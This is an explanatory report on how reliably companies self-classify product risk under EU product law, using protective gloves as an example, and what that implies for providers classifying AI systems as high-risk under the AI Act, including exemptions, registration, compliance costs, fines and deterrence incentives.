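# How reliable is provider self-classification of AI risk? Evidence from medical devices, machinery and toys, and what it implies for the EU AI Act

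## Classifying a product and declaring that it conforms

Self-classification means that the company behind a product decides for itself which legal risk class the product falls into. European Union product law has worked this way for decades. A company that wants to sell a medical device, a machine or a toy in the EU works out which rules apply, how strict they are for its product and, in many cases, whether the product meets them. Often no public authority looks at the result before the first sale. The EU AI Act extends this arrangement to AI systems. The provider (whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name) usually decides whether the system counts as high-risk. AI systems have hardly any track record under the Act yet, so most of the evidence on how reliable these decisions are comes from ordinary products, where the provider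 is called the manufacturer.

### From design to sale

Manufacturers put the CE marking on products such as kettles, chargers and toys themselves; no authority awards it. By affixing it, a manufacturer declares that the product meets every applicable EU requirement and takes full responsibility for that claim. *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2008) sets out this meaning and a template for product laws, which contains definitions, duties for each company in the supply chain, and a choice of checking procedures. The template does not bind companies directly. Legislators made a political commitment to use it when they draft the law for a sector, but they may depart from it for good reason. They named medical devices as one of the sectors likely to need adaptation.

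A company that designs a rubber glove, pays a factory to produce it and plans to sell it in the EU under its own brand is legally the manufacturer, even if it does none of the production itself. The European Commission sets out six steps for such a company, and the first is to identify which laws apply. The EU's 2016 regulation on personal protective equipment may apply, depending on the glove's intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The regulation covers the glove if it is sold to protect cleaners' hands from mild detergents, but not if it is sold to private households to keep hands dry during the washing-up, in which case general consumer safety law still applies.

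The manufacturer then reads the regulation's definitions and chooses one of three risk categories for the product, without an official making or assigning the choice. Category I is a closed list of minimal risks, including contact with cleaning materials "of weak action" and with surfaces no hotter than 50 °C. Category III covers risks that can kill or do irreversible damage to health, including hazardous chemicals. Category II covers all other risks. In the Commission's six steps, choosing the category is part of the third, where the manufacturer works out whether the product needs an independent assessment.

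A product's category determines its route through conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a product meets the legal requirements. EU legislators choose each route from a set of standard "modules", which range from light to strict. A category I glove goes through Module A, which is entirely self-assessment. The maker compiles a technical file with a description, drawings, a risk analysis, a list of the standards it followed and its test reports. It also keeps production in line with that file and declares conformity "on his sole responsibility". Gloves in categories II and III need Module B, in which a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a state, examines the technical design and attests that it meets the requirements. Category III gloves also need outside checks on production. In two intermediate modules, A1 and A2, the maker still declares conformity alone,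 but a notified body or an accredited laboratory inside the company oversees tests or samples the finished goods.

Makers on either route usually use harmonised standards. These are voluntary European technical standards that give those who follow them a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited the standards in its Official Journal. Writing a standard takes six years on average, and in October 2026 the Commission proposed changes that would cut this to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The Commission has also announced reviews of the general framework for product law and of the rules on market surveillance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls these reviews and the standards reform together the "European product act".

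Once the file is complete, the company signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and starts selling. It keeps the file for ten years. If a notified body takes part in controlling production, its identification number follows the CE marking. A category I glove carries the marking without a number.

Each country has market surveillance authorities, which may inspect the glove, but only once it is on sale. An authority can ask the company for its file, giving reasons. If it has grounds to think the glove is dangerous, it evaluates the glove against all the requirements, and it can order the company to fix the fault, withdraw the glove from shops or recall it from users. The company must also act on its own as soon as it has reason to believe the glove does not conform.

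### Why legislators chose self-declaration

Authorities used to write detailed technical law for each product, and in a few sectors they issued the certificates themselves, largely because they did not trust companies with public health and safety. Legislation was very slow because, until 1986, every member state had to agree. In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled in *Cassis de Dijon* that goods lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle be free to enter the others. National authorities then had to admit products that they had no means of vouching for.

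The Council (1985), the body of national ministers that passes EU law, responded with a resolution on a "new approach", under which legislators would write only the essential safety requirements and leave the technical detail to standards bodies. As proof that a product conformed, its maker could choose a third party's certificate, a third party's test results or its own declaration. Member states could not set up controls before sale except in special sectors, but in exchange their authorities could make spot checks. The choice of proof could be narrowed or removed where the hazard called for it. The European Commission's *A global approach to certification and testing* (1989) then proposed the system of modules to put that last idea into practice.

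Speed was the most explicit motive, since a single directive could settle the rules for a very large number of products at once, without constant amendment. The rules addressed cost by requiring legislators to avoid modules that are too burdensome for the risk involved. A shortage of assessors is harder to document as a motive. Presumably nobody could have examined all the goods made in Europe before sale, but the closest the Council came to saying so was to allow for member states that still had to establish "appropriate certification infrastructures".

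In 2008 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union gave a further reason, probably the best one: the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore "best placed" to carry out the assessment. This is hard to dispute when the question is whether a glove resists detergent, because the company knows the rubber compound and the thickness of the fingertips, while an outsider would have to ask. The argument is weaker for the choice of class. The company knows the glove's intended use, but deciding whether that use fits a legal definition requires interpretation. Knowledge of rubber does not help much with that, and the company has a stake in the answer.

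In its original resolution, the Council accepted a maker's own declaration only for products that followed a standard. If no standard existed, or the maker preferred its own solution, the Council wanted an attestation from an independent body. It also intended the approach for fields suited to standards, with products similar enough to share one set of requirements. An authority with good grounds for doubt could ask for the maker's safety test data, and a refusal was reason enough to stop presuming that the product conformed. Less than three months after the resolution, the Council also adopted a directive that made producers liable for damage from defective products, so a false declaration could become expensive after an accident. By 2008 the template for Module A no longer required makers to follow a standard. A maker that has applied no harmonised standard describes its own solution in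 the file, though individual product laws can restore the requirement.

### Scope, class and conformity

A manufacturer who calls a product compliant has made three separate decisions: whether the law applies to the product (scope), how strict the rules for it are (class), and whether it meets the requirements of its class (conformity). A company can get any of these right and the others wrong. For example, a protective glove may resist acid well even though its manufacturer put it in the wrong category.

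These decisions are made in sequence, though, and the outside check comes only at the end. Suppose that the company's glove lets solvent through after ten minutes, and that the company sells it to paint shops. In category III, a notified body examines the design, a permeation test exposes the leak, and the glove gets no certificate. If the company puts the glove in category I instead, no notified body receives an application. The only test report is the company's own, and it may well be for mild detergent rather than solvent. The classification mistake has removed the check most likely to find the leak. Placing a product in a lower class than the law requires is called under-classification. It matters most when it moves the product into self-assessment, since a glove wrongly placed in category II would still have had its design examined.

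A scoping error, in which the company wrongly treats the product as outside the law, leaves an inspector less to check. The company produces no technical file or declaration under that law and does not affix a CE marking. The missing marking does not alert the inspector, because manufacturers must not affix it to products that no CE marking law covers, and the glove looks like any other washing-up glove.

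Over-classification means placing a product in a higher class than the law requires. It costs the company money and takes up a notified body's time, but the notified body sees the file and can point out the mistake.

Others in the supply chain have some chance of catching a class that is too low. Under the 2008 template, an importer must make sure that the manufacturer has carried out the *appropriate* assessment procedure, which in principle means checking the class. A shop or wholesaler need only verify that the marking, documents and contact details are present. The template also lists formal faults that authorities can act on without proving any danger: a missing or improperly affixed marking, a missing or incorrect declaration, and an unavailable or incomplete technical file. The list does not explicitly include a wrong class. To find one, an inspector generally has to open a file that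 looks to be in order and classify the product again.

### Measuring reliability

"Reliable" could mean several things here, and a single percentage can be misleading. The invented figures below are for 100 products under a law with two classes, high and low, where only high-class products need a notified body. Twenty of the products belong in the high class. Two competent outside classifiers with no stake in the result have also classified every product, without consulting each other. To keep the arithmetic simple, they are always right when they agree.

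| Correct class | Provider declares | Products | Outside classifiers agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 14 | 13 |
| High | Low | 6 | 2 |
| Low | High | 4 | 2 |
| Low | Low | 76 | 71 |
| All | | 100 | 88 |

The most important measure for safety is the share of truly high-class products that providers declare as high-class, which is 14 of 20, or 70%. The share of low-class products that providers wrongly declare as high-class is 4 of 80, or 5%. Both measures are needed because providers could score perfectly on either one by putting every product in the same class. Overall accuracy hides how many high-class products providers miss. Providers in the table classified 90 of the 100 products correctly, but declaring every product low-class would have got 80 right without identifying any high-class ones.

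The measured error rate also depends on which products an inspector samples. Of the 82 products declared low-class, 6 are actually high-class, so an inspector who samples only from this group would find an error rate of about 7%. Yet those 6 make up 30% of all the high-class products.

Agreement between competent classifiers, 88% here, tests the rule more than the provider. Some agreement occurs by chance, especially when one class is much larger than the other. If each outsider puts 21 of the 100 products in the high class, guessing at that rate would make them agree on about 67. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance: (88 − 67) / (100 − 67), or about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. Agreement matters because, in practice, an authority, a court or a panel of experts has to decide the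 correct class. If competent people often disagree about the same product, the other two percentages depend on who decides.

### Error, motivated reading and evasion

The six products may have been under-classified for different reasons. One possible reason is honest error. A small firm that buys finished gloves abroad and prints its own name on the packet is legally the manufacturer, but it may know little about the glove and have never heard of category III. Another is a motivated reading of an unclear rule. The phrase "cleaning materials of weak action" sets no numerical limit, so a company can persuade itself that a limescale remover is weak, especially when a higher category would mean a notified body's fee and a delay. A third is deliberate evasion, where the company knows that its customers work with solvents but writes "for light cleaning" on the packet anyway.

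Guidance might prevent the first company's mistake but would not prevent the last one's, which requires inspections and penalties. For the middle company, the obvious remedy is a clearer definition or an official ruling before sale.

These cases are difficult to tell apart from outside, but the figures in the table help a little. Both outsiders classed two of the six products as "high", so ignorance or evasion is a more likely explanation for those two than an unclear rule. The outsiders disagreed about the other four, and the provider may simply have chosen the cheaper of two defensible readings. The direction of the mistakes is also a clue, because plain confusion should produce mistakes both ways. If providers had classed high-class products too low at the same 5% rate at which they classed low-class products too high, they would have misclassified only one of the twenty high-class products.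 They misclassified six, which suggests that something was pushing classifications downwards, although a definition that makes high-class products hard to recognise would produce the same pattern. These statistics cannot settle the case of a single glove, for which an inspector would need evidence of what the company knew, such as records of many sales to paint shops.

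## How the AI Act leaves the risk tier to the provider

The provider of an AI system may have to answer six questions to determine its system's risk tier, whereas the maker of a protective glove chooses between three categories. The provider answers all six itself, mostly from documents that it wrote. The first four are whether the product is legally an AI system, whether the Act bans the use, whether the system is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessor, and whether the Act lists the use as sensitive. If the use is listed, the remaining two are whether an exemption applies and whether the system profiles people, which cancels the exemption.

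The rules are in Article 6, whose amended text the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article also set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for official guidelines with examples. The European Commission published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports an extension to 23 July and a plan to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but inspectors will presumably start from them.

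The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties by sixteen months for listed sensitive uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The legislators did this mainly because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not in place. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply may stay there, and its provider may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design.

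### Whether the Act applies, and whether it bans the use

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The provider judges whether its software meets this definition based on how it works. A program that has learned from past hires which applicants to prefer is an AI system, but one that rejects every applicant without a driving licence because a programmer wrote that rule probably is not. A provider that concludes its software is not AI treats the software as outside the Act, and Article 6 does not require it to record why or to tell anyone.

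Article 5 bans certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons and, since 2 December 2026, generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Here too the provider makes the first judgement, based on the system's purpose and, for the ban on intimate images, also on what the system can foreseeably produce. Only the police's use of live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places needs outside approval in advance. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use, although in an emergency the police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours. The authorisation covers how the police use the system, not how the provider classifies it. The European Commission considers that most systems that fall under an exception to a ban will be high-risk.

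### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside assessor for that product. Annex I lists the relevant product laws, including those on toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. For cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery, the classification rule applies, but the duties for high-risk systems have to be imposed on makers through those sectors' own laws.

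A component can qualify as a safety component through its purpose or through what happens when it fails. A system that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown has a safety purpose. Software that tunes the burner of a household gas appliance to save energy does not, but the European Commission counts it as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. Software that learns when a family wants the heating on does not count, because a fault would only leave the home cold or raise the heating bill. The Commission acknowledges that providers have a high degree of control over the purpose test, since they define the purpose. They have less control over the failure test, which depends on the system's architecture and the ways it can go wrong, although they carry out that analysis too.

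Legislators added three paragraphs to this test in July 2026. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, convenience, performance optimisation or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the burner software is still covered. Under paragraph 1c, if a product needs an outside assessor only because of other risks, such as radio interference, that requirement no longer makes its AI high-risk. The European Parliament and Council explained that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked making the high-risk tier too broad. The additions probably change little for hazardous components, but they give a provider that wants to avoid the tier a list of acceptable purposes to cite.

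The condition about the outside assessor ties the AI tier to a product's classification under its sector's own law. The Act adopts that classification unchanged, so an error in it can carry over. If a company wrongly puts diagnostic software into a medical device class that it may assess alone, the software also drops out of Article 6(1).

Some product laws let a maker avoid an outside assessor (a notified body) by following harmonised standards. The European Commission holds that a toy's AI stays in the high-risk tier even if the maker does this. In its view, the AI is high-risk because the law singles out this kind of toy for closer scrutiny, whichever procedure the maker chooses. A recital in the EU's 2025 toy safety regulation supports the Commission.

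The final Article 43(3), which legislators rewrote in July, fits this reading. It still lets makers of products that contain high-risk AI choose the procedure, which would be pointless if choosing the standards route ended the high-risk status. A maker can therefore have a high-risk system without using a notified body, but only if it also applies harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place, covering all the technical requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter. Makers cannot use this option yet. The only harmonised standard for high-risk systems by October 2026 covered quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and quality management is not a Section 2 requirement.

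If a notified body examines the product, it can question the maker's claim that the AI is not a safety component. Otherwise, no one outside the company is likely to see the claim unless an authority opens an inspection.

### Listed uses and the stated purpose

Stand-alone software mostly enters the high-risk tier through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list is exhaustive, and many uses within each area are not on it. For example, it includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores companies from their balance sheets. An accounting firm's AI system for detecting money laundering is not listed under law enforcement, because the firm uses it to meet its own legal duty and not on behalf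 of the police. Adding a human reviewer makes no difference at this step, because it does not change the system's purpose.

A system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its own documents and sales material. The provider therefore writes the main evidence for its own classification. In its draft, the European Commission limits this freedom in two ways. First, if the provider's documents present a system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. This matters most for general-purpose assistants. Second, a disclaimer fails if the rest of the material contradicts it. For example, a system is high-risk if its provider forbids recruitment in the terms of service but advertises the system with examples of recruiters sorting applicants.

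These two rules let outsiders partly check the classification, since a customer, competitor or journalist can read a sales page without asking for the technical file. The rules are less effective against a careful, consistent provider. If all its documents clearly exclude recruitment, outsiders will find no contradiction, even if the provider suspects that some customers will use the system to screen applicants anyway. A customer that changes the system's purpose in this way can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties, though it may not know this.

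### The exemption and the bar on profiling

A provider whose system is on the list may still keep it out of the high-risk tier. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider does not have to estimate that risk, because it is enough for the system to fit one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
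- It improves the result of a completed human activity.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission confirms in the draft that there is no separate risk test, even though some risk may remain. To compensate, it wants the conditions for the exemption read narrowly, because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights.

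The draft examples show how narrow the exemptions are. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a procedural task, but marking documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it judges evidence that an official has yet to weigh. A system that improves a human's work may flag contradictions in it but not propose a substantially different solution. A system may point out that a decision departs from earlier ones, but it may not derive criteria from those earlier decisions and propose a new assessment. A preparatory tool may give a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, as long as it does not evaluate the case.

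A provider might try to fit these descriptions by dividing its product into modules, such as one that extracts data from applications, one that scores the applications and one that sorts the results. The extraction module could pass as procedural on its own. The Commission would treat all three as a single high-risk system if their joint output materially influences a decision, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case, which the law firm Freshfields calls a "limited carve-out". This rule works well when one company sells all the modules. When an employer buys them from three companies and connects them, each seller can honestly describe its own module as harmless, and it is not obvious who would notice that the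 combination is a high-risk system.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, whichever condition it meets. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which describes it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how well people will do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height is not necessarily profiling. This is probably the hardest limit on the exemption to avoid through careful wording, because most systems that score individuals evaluate personal aspects, and a provider cannot easily describe a score as something else.

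### The file and the register

A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service. According to the European Commission's draft, the file should describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the list, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. National authorities can request the file at any time.

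The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database under Article 49(2). The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in November 2025. The European Parliament and Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but simplified the information that Annex VIII requires for exempted systems. Registration gives authorities a list of exempted systems from which to choose what to inspect, but it does not mean that anyone has approved a system's classification. The Commission also encourages organisations that buy AI to consult the list.

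However, both duties apply only to providers who accept that their system is on the list and claim the exemption. A provider that decides its use is not listed, or that its software is not AI, has no assessment to document under Article 6(4) and nothing to register. If it is wrong, its system is like the glove that its maker wrongly treats as outside the law. The duties also give a provider that wants to avoid attention a reason to argue that its system is not listed instead of claiming the exemption. An inspector who sampled the database would miss these unregistered systems and could infer little about them from the error rate among the registered ones.

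### Who checks the high-risk systems

A provider that does place its system in the high-risk tier usually checks its own compliance as well. Under Article 43, providers of listed systems in seven of the eight areas assess their own conformity without an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The exception is biometrics, where a provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. AI systems in regulated products follow the product law's procedure, which usually requires a notified body unless the maker can self-assess by applying such standards.

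Under-classification therefore does a different harm here than it did for the glove, which lost its outside examination. A recruitment or credit-scoring system does not get an outside examination even when it is classified correctly. Under-classification instead removes the tier's requirements, including risk management, controls on training data, technical documentation and human oversight, as well as the duties of the organisation that uses the system. The provider also no longer has to assess itself against those requirements, which it might have done badly.

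### A CV tool with five purposes

Suppose a company's software extracts education, skills and experience from a CV and can compare them with a job description. The results below follow from the draft guidelines, and each stated purpose is close to one of the European Commission's examples.

| Stated purpose | Result | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Organise incoming CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Listed use, exempt | As an exempted system |
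| Score applicants against the vacancy and show the recruiter the top five | High-risk | As a high-risk system |
| Look for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, using anonymised records | Listed use, exempt | As an exempted system |
| Compare hiring decisions with earlier patterns and evaluate the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk, because of profiling | As a high-risk system |
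| Advise applicants on adapting their CVs to a vacancy | Not a listed use | None |

A tool that ranks job applicants for recruiters cannot use the exemption from the high-risk tier, because it evaluates people and its scores influence who gets an interview, even if the recruiter is free to ignore them. A tool that advises applicants makes much the same comparison between a CV and a vacancy, but it is not a listed high-risk use. The Commission reasons that the applicant controls the tool and uses it outside the employer's selection process. Almost identical software could therefore be high-risk when sold to employers and fall in no tier when sold to applicants.

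The line between the first two rows is less clear than the table suggests. The Commission treats a CV database "that can be searched by recruiters" as exempt. Another of its examples is a high-risk tool that generates a shortlist of profiles matching criteria recruiters enter, such as years of experience and technical skills. The tool finds some of those profiles in the agency's own CV databases. A search with filters also returns a list of matching profiles, so careful lawyers could easily disagree about whether a given search tool is exempt. The Commission is also inconsistent about the basis for the exemption, describing the CV database as a narrow procedural task but citing the provision on preparatory tasks.

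A company in this position has a strong incentive to call its search box a filing system. It could not rely on that description if its sales page promised to "find your best candidates in seconds" or if it sold a scoring module to work with the database. But if the company describes the product modestly everywhere and the search results appear in order of fit, only someone who tries the software is likely to discover the ranking.

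### Whether the exemption invites evasion

While the Act was still under negotiation, digital-rights groups objected that the exemption lets a provider decide whether its own system stays out of the high-risk tier, even though the provider saves money if it does. Nobody approves the claim in advance, the conditions depend on words like "narrow" and "preparatory", and a successful claim removes all the high-risk duties. The authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies its system to avoid those duties, but they must first detect the misclassification.

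The European Commission defends the exemption as proportionate. Without it, the high-risk tier would include software that schedules interviews, confirms that a lawyer belongs to the bar or emails applicants to acknowledge receipt. The draft gives all of these as listed uses that benefit from the exemption. The Commission's broad reading of the list strengthens the argument, because it counts any analysis that affects an applicant's access to later stages as filtering. Without an exemption, the provider of a tool that sends acknowledgement emails would have the same duties as the provider of a ranking algorithm. Makers of harmless tools would also be tempted to deny that their tools were on the list, and those tools would then disappear from the register.

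That is a good reason to have an exemption, but not to let providers grant it to themselves without review. Legislators could have given an authority a few weeks to object after each registration, which would have briefly delayed the makers of scheduling software and created a good deal of work for the authorities. Instead, they chose to rely on correcting errors after sale.

Under Article 6, the Commission must delete a condition if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection, and it may add or modify conditions if there is evidence that more systems are harmless. Registration involves little paperwork, but the legislators' decision to keep it matters because much of that evidence would have to come from the register and from the files that authorities request.

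## What a provider gains and risks by choosing a lower tier

A provider that keeps its system out of the high-risk tier avoids the cost of that tier's duties and can often start selling sooner. But an authority that disagrees with the classification can fine the provider or take the product off the market. In the standard economic model, from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), someone who cares only about money breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. This calculation suggests that the AI Act's fines should deter large providers fairly well and small ones badly. Firms obey rules more often than the model predicts, but much of the evidence for this comes from industries that inspectors know well.

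### The break-even chance of being caught

Suppose a provider knows that its system belongs in the high-risk tier. Let G be what it gains by declaring a lower tier, meaning the compliance cost it avoids plus the value of earlier sales. Let L be what it loses if caught: the fine, the profit lost in a withdrawal, and the customers who leave. If p is the chance of being caught while the product is on sale, the provider gains from under-classifying when

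G > p × L

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even chance of being caught, p* = G / L. With a gain of €100,000 and a loss of €1 million, p* is 10%, so a provider that thinks its chance of being caught is below 10% will under-classify. The higher p* is, the more inspection it takes to deter the provider. If G is larger than L, p* is above 100% and no amount of inspection is enough.

A provider is caught, though, only if an authority examines the classification and concludes that the tier is wrong. Let p now be only the chance of an examination, and q the chance that the examining authority judges the tier too low. The provider gains when G > p × q × L, and the break-even chance of examination becomes p* = G / (q × L). For a tool that openly ranks job applicants, q is close to 1. For the searchable CV database, about which careful lawyers could disagree, q might be one half, and the authority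 would then have to examine twice as many such products to deter their providers equally well.

Unclear rules also reduce L. Under Article 80, an authority can fine a provider that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, but a provider with a defensible reading of the rules can deny that intent.

Many companies find the rules unclear. In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), small and medium-sized firms reported uncertainty about the Act's scope and applicable rules more often than any other difficulty, at 30%. In a survey of companies that had signed up to prepare for the Act early, 75% of the 44 respondents named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. Both surveys predate the draft guidelines on classification, which probably raised q for systems that closely match one of the guidelines' examples.

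### What compliance costs

Estimates of the compliance cost per system range from under €15,000 to several hundred thousand euros, mainly because they count different things. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied the original proposal, gives the lowest estimate, at €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. This excludes the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping that providers of high-risk systems must have. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff defended the omission by saying that most companies making AI already had such a system.

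The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), carried out by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, gives the most detailed figures. It puts the cost of the substantive requirements at €29,277 a year for a system worth €170,000, assuming that the firm did none of the required work before. A firm with 100 employees would pay another €193,000 to €330,050 to set up a quality system and get one product through assessment, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. A firm that only had to upgrade an existing quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 up front.

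The researchers based these estimates on the rules for medical devices, so they include audits by an outside body. In product law, these audits are often the main expense a lower class avoids. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025), calls avoiding the outside auditor, known as a notified body, the "key benefit" of lower device classes. But most providers of listed AI systems assess themselves and would not pay for the audits. Without them, the one-off cost falls to between €124,900 and €224,900 for a new quality system and between €49,650 and €69,650 for an upgrade. Providers that do need an outside assessor may pay more than estimated, because the researchers assumed €1,550 a day for the audit and BSI (2025), a British certification company, charges €2,390.

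Industry groups tend to quote the top of the range. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) cites initial costs of up to €319,000 for a small or medium-sized firm, plus up to €150,000 a year. The €319,000 matches the upper estimate in the European Commission's study for a firm with 50 employees and no quality system, and that estimate already includes outside audits and the first year's upkeep. CEPS similarly criticised a widely quoted figure of €400,000 in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), pointing out that only a firm with no quality system would bear the full cost of one.

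*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a newer estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which it attributes to the Commission. The estimate applies to systems already under product-safety and quality-management rules, so it is a poor guide for a start-up that sells recruitment software.

None of these estimates is very reliable. The researchers priced the firm's own labour at €32 an hour, which most of the experts they consulted thought too low for AI staff, and they did not estimate the cost of delayed sales. The European Commission later estimated from a company survey that compliance would cost 34% more without harmonised standards. The average is 34% only if the 40% of respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would give about 57%.

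### What the Act can take back

The amended Article 99, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, caps the fine for breaching a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two. In July 2026 legislators extended this concession to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine dropped from €15 million to €3 million.

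The maximum fine is higher for banned practices, at €35 million or 7% of turnover, so the provider of a banned system has a reason to present it as merely high-risk. Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A provider that defends a low tier with false documentation therefore risks a second fine.

Authorities will often impose less than the maximum fine. They must consider, as appropriate, how much the provider gained financially, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and whether it reported the infringement itself. Article 80 provides for a fine if the provider misclassified the system to get around the requirements or failed to correct it by the authority's deadline. A provider that made an honest mistake, or appears to have made one, may therefore avoid a fine by correcting the system before that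 deadline, and it keeps the money it saved by complying late. Article 99 might allow a fine for the missed duties themselves, but no court has ruled on this.

### Two providers

Suppose two companies each sell a tool that ranks job applicants, and each considers describing it as a filing system. The small company has 100 employees and no quality system, while the large one already has a quality system. Each expects to sell its tool for three years, and the authority imposes the maximum fine if it finds that the company chose the wrong tier.

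| | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover (assumed) | €10 million | €2 billion |
| Compliance cost avoided | €450,000 | €1.5 million (assumed) |
| Value of earlier sales (assumed) | €50,000 | €3 million |
| **Gain, G** | **€500,000** | **€4.5 million** |
| Maximum fine | €300,000 | €60 million |
| Profit lost through withdrawal and departing customers (assumed) | €700,000 | €30 million |
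| **Loss, L** | **€1 million** | **€90 million** |
| Break-even chance if q = 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Break-even chance if q = ½ | 100% | 10% |

The small provider's compliance cost comes from the European Commission's study and excludes outside audits. It includes about €175,000 for setup, plus three years of upkeep and of meeting the requirements. Article 99 of the AI Act determines the maximum fines.

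Even the maximum fine for the small provider is less than the cost of complying, so the fine alone would not deter it from choosing a lower tier even if it were certain to be caught. Any deterrence comes from the prospect of losing the product and its customers. The law therefore deters the small provider much less than the large one, although the small one may know less about the rules. Legislators had a reason for the lower cap, since a €15 million fine would destroy a firm of this size.

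In the first case, the break-even chances spread over three years are about 21% a year for the small provider and under 2% a year for the large one. Market surveillance figures are needed to judge whether inspectors reach either rate.

The results are sensitive to the inputs. The small provider's break-even chance would fall from 50% to about 20% if it already had a quality system, and to 9% if its whole compliance cost were the €40,400 that Mills reports. If authorities imposed only a tenth of the maximum fine, the small provider's chance would rise to 68% and the large provider's would rise from 5% to 12.5%. The contrast between the two firms remains under these changes, but the percentages are not forecasts.

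### Customers, courts and professional pride

The calculation leaves out people who can punish a provider without waiting for an inspector, of whom customers are probably the most important. Mills reports that contracts increasingly require AI suppliers to guarantee compliance, and that buyers ask for evidence of it. A large employer with a legal department might reject a ranking tool that has no high-risk file, or sue its supplier if the guarantee turns out to be false. But a high-risk system also brings duties for the organisation that uses it, so a small employer may well prefer a supplier who promises it will have no such duties. In that case the lower tier wins customers, and G is larger than in the table.

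Liability suits add more to L for some products than for others. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court can presume that a product is defective if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage in question. This would help someone injured by a misclassified medical device or machine, but it does little for a rejected job applicant, because the directive compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data. The applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, and would first have to find out that software ranked the applications. Insurers could ask for the classification file as a further check before they cover a provider, though they would need staff who can judge it.

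Some managers also want to obey the law, or at least think it is good for business. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) broadly welcomed the Act, citing common standards, a level playing field and public trust. Companies could easily say this in an interview without meaning it, but their interest in a level playing field is plausible, because a provider that has paid for compliance has good reason to report a competitor that has not.

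### Why firms comply more than fines predict

American pollution control provides the best-known test of the simple calculation. Winston Harrington observed in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) that inspections were infrequent and fines rare and small, yet most firms seemed to comply most of the time. He showed that a regulator can achieve this by moving violators into a group that it inspects more often and punishes more harshly. A firm may then comply to stay out of that group, even though the fine for a single violation is less than the cost of complying.

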